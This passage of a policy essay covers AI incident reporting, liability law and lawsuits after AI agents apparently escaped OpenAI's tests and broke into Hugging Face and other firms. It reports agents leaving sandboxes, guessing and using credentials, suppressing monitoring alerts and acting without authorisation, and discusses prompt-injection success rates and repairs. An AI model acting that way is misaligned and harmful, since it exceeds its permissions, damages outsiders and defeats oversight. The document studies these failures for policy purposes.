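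OpenAI could have relied on the exemption with more confidence if the unreleased research model had acted alone, but about 5% of the agents' activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The duty to report an almost identical attack might therefore depend on which models the developer happened to include in the test.

Companies have sometimes reported incidents even when it was unclear that the law required it. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, although Hennis (2026), a consultant, doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode met the Act's definition. Hennis points to a sentence in the code under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny,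 and a less prominent company might not have filed a report.

Regulators can still investigate after a company reports an incident. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

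### Late reports and near misses

Without a clear deadline, companies tend to finish their own inquiries before reporting a failure. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A Google model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had guessed credentials and treated their use as permitted by the test.

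Staged deadlines like those of the Cyber Resilience Act suit such cases, because the early warning does not have to explain the cause. But an early warning helps victims only if it reaches them. Under the AI Act and SB 53, the developer reports to an authority, not to the company whose servers its agents have entered. Breach-notification laws are better in this respect, because they require notice to the people who may be harmed.

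In aviation, much of the learning comes from events in which nobody was hurt. The AI equivalent is what the Code of Practice calls a near miss, an event that might have led to a serious incident but did not. Developers who have signed the code must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they report them only as background to a serious incident. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

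A rule requiring companies to report near misses might have helped at OpenAI. A report on the security alarm of 27 June would have reached a regulator two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. But somebody would have had to recognise the alarm as a near miss, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

NASA's system avoids this problem because a pilot can report without asking the airline. A similar channel would let an engineer at an AI company describe a strange test run to a neutral body. The Code of Practice already discourages companies from retaliating against staff who take concerns to the authorities, but blowing the whistle is a much bigger step than filling in a routine form.

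It also matters who receives the reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and list the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers among the main design decisions. In aviation, someone who has made a mistake will probably tell NASA more than they would tell the FAA, which regulates them. GovAI wants governments to try "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. These could shelter careless companies, so they should have limits like those in aviation, where the protection doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations.

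### From report to repair

An airworthiness directive works because mechanics can replace the faulty part. Similarly, software engineers can usually rewrite the faulty lines and send out an update, after which the same attack fails on every updated copy. An AI model's response to a hostile email depends on billions of weights that also produce the rest of its behaviour, so there is no faulty line to rewrite.

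A developer who learns of a successful prompt injection has several possible repairs, and the most reliable ones cost the most usefulness.

| Repair | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported text | That wording | Paraphrases of it |
| Train the model on the attack and variants of it | Many similar attacks | New wordings, and possible side effects on other behaviour |
| Remove or restrict a tool | One kind of harm, whatever the wording | Harm through other tools or through the answer itself |
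| Withdraw the model | All harm from that model | The same weakness in its replacement |

OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only about a day. They fixed the software but did not address the underlying cause, which was the models' tendency to look for a way out.

Unlike makers of aircraft and cameras, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer within hours, without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update.

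Because most repairs to a model are partial, a regulator should ask for the attack success rate before and after the repair, measured with adaptive attacks, rather than whether the model has been fixed. Suppose attacks succeeded on 20% of tasks before retraining and on 4% afterwards. The repair is worth having, but if a service received 10,000 comparable attacks a month, about 400 would still succeed.

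The Cyber Resilience Act does not fit weaknesses such as prompt injection well. Makers must file a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. That period might never start for prompt injection if only a complete fix counted. But if any mitigation counts, a maker could add a weak filter, file its final report and leave the agent almost as easy to manipulate as before. The authorities should require the final report to state how much risk remains.

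### More flaws than anyone can fix

Engineers know how to repair ordinary flaws, but AI now finds them faster than people repair them. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

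Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% have a recorded fix. The real share may be higher, because a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the flaws to have been fixed.

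The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck. But that share has stayed roughly constant while the total has grown from under 50,000 last year to 100,000. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

Maintainers also don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. If the 1.4% applied to Anthropic's ledger, attackers would eventually exploit about 71 of its 5,083 flaws. Fixing 217 flaws at random would cover about three of those 71. Fixing the 217 most dangerous might cover most of them, so a good ranking could help more than more reports would.

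A law that only required companies to report more flaws could make matters worse, because many maintainers are volunteers and every report takes time to read. The law could reasonably require companies that use AI to search for flaws to supply a tested repair with each report, or help pay for one. Claude has already repaired some of the code in Anthropic's verification project. Maintainers would still have to review each repair, but that is usually quicker than writing it.

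### Too many reports, and who reads them

The same problem could arise with reports of AI incidents. Dempsey's count of tens of thousands includes many incidents that may have done no harm. If an analyst needed one hour for each report, 20,000 reports would occupy about 11 people for a year. An agency could afford that, and NASA handles more reports. But so many AI agents are running that the number of reports could grow much faster than any agency's staff, and a serious report could get lost among trivial ones.

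The Cyber Resilience Act limits the number of reports by requiring them only for flaws that attackers are exploiting, which would reduce this year's 100,000 to about 1,400. Arnold and Llerena suggest urgent reports for the few severe incidents and periodic, combined reports for the rest. A company might send a quarterly table of how often its agents left their test environments, how far they got and what stopped them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones, so that incidents below a narrow legal threshold can still be reported.

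Deciding how much to publish is harder for AI security failures than for plane crashes, because a report that describes a working attack may well help attackers, while a crash report doesn't help anyone cause another crash. For ordinary software, researchers commonly wait to publish the details until a fix is available. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national team can delay passing a report on, but only in exceptional circumstances and on justified security grounds. Neither approach suits an attack that has no complete fix, since waiting for one could mean never publishing. Authorities could share the attack itself with other developers in confidence and publish only its success rate, the kind of agent affected and the measures that lowered that rate.

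Too much secrecy also does harm. Arnold and Llerena note that some of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from outsiders, including employees of rival companies, who worked from published facts. They also object that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. If a warning stays in an office in Illinois, it cannot help the federal government or another developer. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, likewise says in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that timely warnings have to reach the right people.

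Those people also need the skill and authority to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. Several civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, have urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation, even after a serious incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely.

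METR's investigation at OpenAI was useful but fell short of an NTSB inquiry. OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily and set the period under study, and the investigators had only six days. A public investigator would need the legal power to demand records, and developers would have to keep them. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 4 July, it accidentally wiped the agents' message board. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would forbid providers from altering a system in ways that affect later analysis until they have informed the authorities. Applied strictly, that could delay an urgent repair. Because computer systems are easy to copy, a better rule would require the developer to save a complete copy and then repair the original at once.

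## Liability, lawsuits and shutdown orders

A company that has reported a failure may still have little reason to prevent the next one if other people pay for the damage. Liability rules can make the company pay while letting it choose how to fix the problem. They can also work quickly, as they did in 2015 when US shops became responsible for much of the fraud from counterfeit payment cards.

### Who pays for card fraud

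The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds data that never changes, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces new data for each payment, which makes copied data useless. The UK had almost completely switched to chips by 2006. US shops had little reason to buy chip readers, because the bank that issued a card normally paid for fraud in shops.

From 1 October 2015, a shop that could read only the magnetic stripe bore the cost of fraud with a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips, or if neither had. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks made this change through the rules that banks and shops accept when they handle cards, so it needed no statute, and the networks could enforce it without a court. When a customer reported a fraudulent payment and the bank held the shop liable, the shop's payment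 processor took the money back from the shop's account, a procedure called a chargeback.

By the end of 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 80% at shops with chip readers, according to Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent*. The fall across all shops was smaller, because many still read the magnetic stripe. Some criminals had probably moved to shops without chip readers, so the 80% overstates the effect on fraud as a whole.

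*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, examined who paid for fraud in the first year. Shops' fraud losses on in-person card payments authorised by signature rose from $1.02 to $6.88 per $10,000 of sales. Most of that increase was a transfer of losses from banks to shops, since the overall fraud rate on magnetic-stripe payments had not risen. Shops lost $9.24 per $10,000 on stripe payments and 2 cents per $10,000 on chip payments.

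The incentive was strongest where fraud was most common. At the measured rates, a department store taking $100m a year in magnetic-stripe payments would lose about $254,000 to fraud, while a restaurant chain with the same sales would lose about $30,000. With chip readers, either would lose around $100. Chip payments already made up 32% of in-person sales at department stores and 46% at grocers, but only 13% at restaurants. So the businesses with more to lose adopted chips faster, although large chains may also have found it easier to get their readers certified.

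The change had side effects. Some small and medium-sized shops had bought readers but were still liable while they waited for certification. Visa later stopped banks from charging back counterfeit payments under $25. Fraud also grew online, where a chip does not help. Credit card fraud on remote payments rose from $15.50 per $10,000 in 2015 to $18.70 in 2016. Losses quadrupled at petrol stations, which the networks had given until 2020 to switch. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that criminals were exploiting the stripe while they still could.

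The card networks had an easier task than a court dealing with an AI agent. They knew of a device that almost eliminated this type of fraud, and the shops liable for the losses could buy it. Every loss also had a date, an amount and an identifiable shop.

### Who has to prove the fault

Anderson's 2001 paper describes a similar effect with cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, customers had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and eventually suffered a wave of fraud. This difference in liability helps explain why US banks had less fraud despite spending less on security.

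Banks in the two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of liability. But it is a good reason to pay attention to the burden of proof. Someone whose AI agent has emptied her bank account is in much the same position as the British customer, because the company that runs the agent holds the records of what the agent did.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

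B < P × L

A precaution usually reduces the probability of harm without removing it, so the right comparison is between its cost and the fall in expected loss. In the earlier worked example, the firm preferred to spend $1.39m on security and accept a 5% risk of a $100m loss. Spending another $1.61m would cut the risk to 1% and the expected loss by $4m, so the firm is obliged to spend it. The firm is not obliged to spend a further $2.30m to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, because that would reduce the expected loss by only $0.9m.

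A firm that spends $3.00m has therefore taken reasonable care, so the victims get nothing if a breach happens anyway. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. The table compares the two rules for a product that earns $3.5m a year before these costs and has no other benefit to anyone.

| Rule | Security spending that suits the firm best ($m) | Firm's total expected cost ($m) | Expected loss left with others ($m) | Firm's profit on the product ($m) |
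|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1.39 | 2.39 | 4.00 | 1.11 |
| Negligence | 3.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Strict liability | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

Negligence and strict liability lead the firm to spend the same amount on security, but they differ in who bears the remaining risk. Under negligence, the firm keeps selling a product that costs society $0.5m a year more than it is worth, because outsiders bear $0.8m of the cost. Under strict liability, the firm bears that cost itself, so it withdraws the product or offers it only to customers for whom it is worth more. The economist Steven Shavell set out this argument in 1980.

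The case for strict liability is especially strong for prompt injection and other open-ended types of attack, because even the best available precautions leave a substantial risk. Under a negligence rule, a court can ask only whether an email agent had the known safeguards. If it did, users and outsiders bear the losses from attacks that still succeed, and the developer has no financial reason to keep the agent away from sensitive mailboxes. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to do that and to look for better defences. US courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting, that are dangerous even when people do them carefully.

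Strict liability can also drive out products that are worth having. A free tool that finds security flaws may benefit thousands of companies, but its maker would have to pay for every accident. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to uses in which an agent can do serious damage to outsiders.

Whichever rule applies, a court needs to estimate the risk, and an accident can look more predictable in hindsight than it was. OpenAI's unused monitors are a fairly clear case under the Hand rule. The company had already built them, and running them on its hacking tests would probably have cost little compared with a break-in at another company. But in negligence cases, US courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak drove their customers away. This limit on compensation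 could also apply to many losses from AI security failures.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, not on negligence. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is roughly an activity that harms or endangers a community at large.

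The complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It attributes this to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has confirmed some of the underlying facts, but their legal significance is still disputed.

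| Allegation | Evidence so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards during testing | OpenAI confirms this for the July tests, and says it wanted to measure the models' full ability | Whether the tests had enough other protection |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI confirms that staff saw some activity in May and let a test continue after the alarm of 27 June | How much the people in charge understood |
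| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office | What counted as a loss of control, and how many cases did harm |
| OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards | The state contrasts OpenAI's assurances with its conduct | Which statements were false or misleading |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | The state says it received mostly public material and redacted messages; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively | What the subpoenas required and what OpenAI withheld |

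Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint refers to losses of control, some of which may have ended without reaching anyone else's systems, so the figure does not necessarily mean 80 similar attacks. The state says that OpenAI refused to provide the details that would settle the matter.

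OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The comparison with other labs would be a weak defence in a negligence case. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for having no working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

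### Is an unsafe test a public nuisance?

Traditionally, public nuisance law covered cases such as a factory polluting the local water with chemicals. A court could order the owner to pay for the clean-up. Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024) explains that lawyers have spent decades trying to extend the doctrine to lawful products such as guns, fast food and opioids, and that courts and leading commentators have warned against this.

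California courts have reached mixed results. One judge rejected a claim against opioid makers after weighing the social usefulness of their activity against the harm it did, according to Legal Newsline's *Loss for opioid lawyers seeking public nuisance payout*. In January 2026, an appeal court let a claim against PepsiCo over the sale of a lawful product continue for the time being. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*, the court only declined to review the case early, so it did not endorse the claim.

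The case against OpenAI is more like the factory case than the fast food case. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the damage spread from its own computers, not from a lawful product that it sold and somebody else misused.

Causation should also be fairly easy to establish for the Hugging Face attack. In the federal court for the Northern District of California (2025), plaintiffs suing Exxon over plastic waste combined nuisance and unfair competition claims, as California has done here. Exxon disputed causation, and the court held that a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that its contribution must be more than negligible or theoretical, according to Morgan Lewis' *Plastics Recycling Fraud and the Continued Expansion of Public Nuisance Claims* (2025). OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so their contribution was far from negligible.

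The state will find it harder to show that the tests endangered the public and not just a handful of companies. It argues that a future loss of control could affect almost anything that relies on a computer or the internet. The judge will have to decide how much evidence that prediction needs. OpenAI can also argue that testing a model's hacking ability is socially useful because it shows what protections the model needs. The state's best answer is that OpenAI could have run the same tests with better isolation and closer supervision.

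The deception claim avoids much of this difficulty. A court can compare what OpenAI told people about its safeguards with what it did, without deciding whether any given failure caused an attack. But a company can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, which would not make anyone safer.

### Penalties and court orders

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, plus the return of money that people and organisations lost. Boone reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question.

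The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5bn.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum. A judge could require the company to isolate its tests, monitor them, and stop them when an agent escapes. Courts rarely have the technical knowledge to determine whether OpenAI was complying, so an independent monitor would probably need to inspect the systems. The order would bind only OpenAI, though rivals might copy its terms to avoid being sued.

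### Other lawsuits and investigations

A public interest law nonprofit sued over the July attack in September, before California did and also in a California court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The nonprofit argued, much as California did, that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in.

State attorneys general from both parties are scrutinizing OpenAI. The 15 who told the company in August to preserve its records were Republicans (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced an inquiry into OpenAI and its chief executive (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California Attorney General Bonta, a Democrat, served a subpoena in late September as part of his state's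 own inquiry (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

Most of the activity in the attack came from an unreleased research prototype. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, inaccurately describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had "released".

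In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some experts think this could include an agent's unauthorised hacking.

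Other lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and do not concern agents breaking into computers. In October eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits of this kind that share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

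Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI could still affect liability for agents. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If the case reaches a judgment, it may offer early guidance on how a court applies these doctrines to an AI model.

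### Hacking without a human hacker

If OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face themselves, prosecutors would have an obvious case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that a report on the incident would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing access without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, would not consider a charge under the present law.

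Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI and cybersecurity, thinks there may be room for a criminal case. He argues that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it did not know they might, because after several such incidents every developer knows. This is a strong argument that developers are now careless if they test agents without good isolation. It is weaker as an argument for criminal liability, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break into other systems without knowing that its own agents are breaking into a particular one.

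One of OpenAI's agents wrote that its action was "arguably unauthorized". US law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, so the same words from an employee could have been powerful evidence against the company. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's written reasoning the same way. Congress could avoid the question by making it an offence to run a dangerous test recklessly. A trial would then focus on the decisions of the people who set up the test. The offence would also not cover the many cases in which an agent makes an unauthorised request by mistake.

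### Proving what caused a loss

It is easy to show that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but much harder to show which of a developer's choices caused an agent to go wrong. An article in the National Law Review questions whether courts can apply the usual analysis of design defects to language models, since nobody can trace a particular output to a particular line of code. A victim can often avoid this problem by blaming the software around the model. If an email agent followed a stranger's instruction to send them a client list, the victim can argue that the maker should have blocked messages to unknown recipients, without explaining why the model followed the instruction.

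A victim who sues must still show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented her loss. Suppose a safeguard cuts an attack's success rate from 20% of tasks to 4%. Without it, 20 of every 100 tasks end in a leak, and the safeguard would have prevented 16 of those leaks. The probability that it would have prevented any one victim's loss is therefore 80%. Civil courts normally require only that something be more likely than not, so she would meet this requirement.

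Now suppose the best available safeguard only cuts the rate to 12%. It would have prevented eight of the 20 leaks, so the probability that it would have prevented any given victim's leak is 40%, and all 20 victims lose their cases. The developer pays nothing, although its omission caused eight leaks. Defences against prompt injection are often partial, so the ordinary standard of proof could leave developers with too little reason to adopt them. A court could instead award each victim 40% of her loss, as some US courts do when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. The court would need good measurements of attack success rates with and without the safeguard.

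The attacker usually cannot be made to pay, and several companies may share responsibility for one agent, since one firm trained the model, another built the agent, and an employer chose its permissions. One way to divide the loss is to follow the card networks' rule, which charged whichever side had failed to adopt the chip. The agent's maker could bear the cost of a fraudulent payment if it never offered an approval step for payments, and the employer could pay if it switched that step off.

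Victims also need access to records. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes software producers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm, and it lets courts presume that a product was defective if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence. That brings the burden of proof closer to the American rule for cash machines. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

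### Losses that nobody can pay

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $10m cannot lose more than that, so making it liable for the full $100m in the worked example changes nothing. The largest AI companies can pay far more, but a bad enough incident could cost more than even they could pay. Money also cannot fully make up for some harms, such as deaths.

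Lawmakers could require companies to buy insurance. An insurer that charges careful companies less gives companies a reason to improve, if it can measure how careful they are. AI agents pose a further problem because many of an insurer's customers may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10m claim. Claims will average $100m a year. If the failures are unrelated, claims will almost never exceed $250m in a year. If one new attack works against every company at once, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and $10bn in the hundredth. The average is the same, but the insurer will go bankrupt when the attack comes unless it holds much larger reserves.

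The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, requires US nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a common fund if one of them has a large accident. AI companies could do the same. However, the Act also caps the industry's liability, which leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets stated conditions. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some claims over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. The card networks' rule had the same effect, because a shop with a working chip reader normally did not have to pay for fraud committed with a counterfeit card.

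That arrangement made sense because the chip almost eliminated counterfeiting. A law that protected every company with a filter against prompt injection would be much riskier, since attackers can revise their messages until one gets through, and a company that had installed a filter would have no reason to do more. Lawmakers could instead protect only companies whose agents run inside software that blocks harmful actions even when an inspector replaces the model with a hostile program. They could also limit the protection to punitive damages, so that victims are still compensated for their losses.

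California's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to investigate less or publish less. Complete immunity for anything a company discloses would go too far, because companies could escape liability by confessing. The aviation rule, which keeps only the official report on an accident's cause out of court, would be a better compromise, because victims could still use other evidence, such as the agents' logs.

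### Orders to shut down a model

Courts usually award damages long after the harm, so lawsuits are a poor response to an attack that is still under way. They are also a poor remedy for a loss too large for anyone to pay. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Sabin.

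An emergency power of this sort can be worth using even when a warning is probably wrong. Suppose that stopping a model for a day costs its users and developer $20m, and that a real attack would cause $500m of damage. If the shutdown would prevent that damage, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack exceeds 20/500, or 4%. Officials could therefore be right to act on warnings even if 19 in 20 are false. Acting on a hundred such warnings a year would cost $2bn in shutdowns and prevent $2.5bn in damage, which leaves little room for error in either estimate.

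Officials would need clear criteria for shutdown orders, a short time limit on each order, and a quick way for the company to appeal. Slowing a model or disconnecting its tools may often be enough. If a hospital relies on a model to summarise patient records, for example, officials could cut off agents' internet access without interrupting the summaries.

A power to order shutdowns would not have helped Hugging Face, because officials would not have known to use it. Even OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after it ended. OpenAI's staff were best placed to stop the agents. A law could require developers to halt a test automatically when an agent gets out of its sandbox, and to restart it only after someone outside the test team has reviewed what happened. Shutdown orders would still be useful if a developer refused to stop, but the power would have to cover models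 in testing as well as those on sale.

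## Where national rules do not reach

A government can make a company withdraw a dangerous model only if it has power over the company and the company still controls the model. The company loses that control once other people have downloaded copies. Rules can also miss developers in other countries, models that companies use only in-house, and abilities that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

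### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter every request, ban a customer or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers when it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without filters. They can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. When a model has dangerous abilities, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

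Rescorla concludes that governments cannot in practice stop sophisticated people from misusing AI. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation, a ban in one country leaves copies available in others, and criminals would ignore it. Filters on commercial models only send such people elsewhere. Rescorla therefore argues that governments should concentrate on the damage that misuse does.

This argument is hard to answer for models that are already public and attackers with skill and money, but it is less convincing for models not yet published and for attackers who would give up if the work became slower or more expensive.

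The delay that a rule on closed models can achieve depends on how far open-weight models trail them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of leading open-weight models on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

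The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, but the two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show whether the lag is still shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would mean that open-weight models are weaker in practice than those scores suggest.

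An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. This leads many users to a hosting company, which the law can reach. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because a criminal group can rent or buy the hardware, and The Decoder reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than closed ones.

| Who must follow the rule | What it can require | Who escapes it |
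|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Safety tests, and no publication if the model fails | Developers abroad, and anyone using a model that is already public |
| Companies that host models for others | Filters, identity checks, records of use | Anyone with their own hardware |
| Businesses that build a model into a product | Limited permissions and approval steps | Criminals and private users |
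| Government suppliers | Use of approved models only | Everyone else |

Rules for businesses would protect Nadia, the accountant with the email assistant, just as well if her assistant ran on an open-weight model, because the limits are in the software around the model. Rescorla thinks governments can also restrict which models are used in areas such as defence, but doubts that a ban on all commercial use would work. One reason to restrict models is that a developer could secretly train one to write insecure code for particular customers, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

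A test before release is the most valuable of these requirements, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In 2024 the US agency NTIA recommended setting criteria for which models should undergo one. But the voluntary US review scheme completed this August covers the closed models with the strongest hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from American companies, as Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). A compulsory scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

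Restrictions also have drawbacks for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to pressure hosting companies and tighten its purchasing rules, and warns that a series of such steps could concentrate power over AI in the executive and the intelligence agencies. Leicht suggests research into removing dangerous abilities from a model so that nobody can easily train them back in. This may not be possible, but if it were, developers could publish weights with much less risk.

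### Developers in other countries

After the Hugging Face attack, Schneier argued that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. In the passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he writes that any regulation would have to be global, which feels like "an impossible prospect in today’s world". He also expects AI companies' money to make national rules in the United States ineffective.

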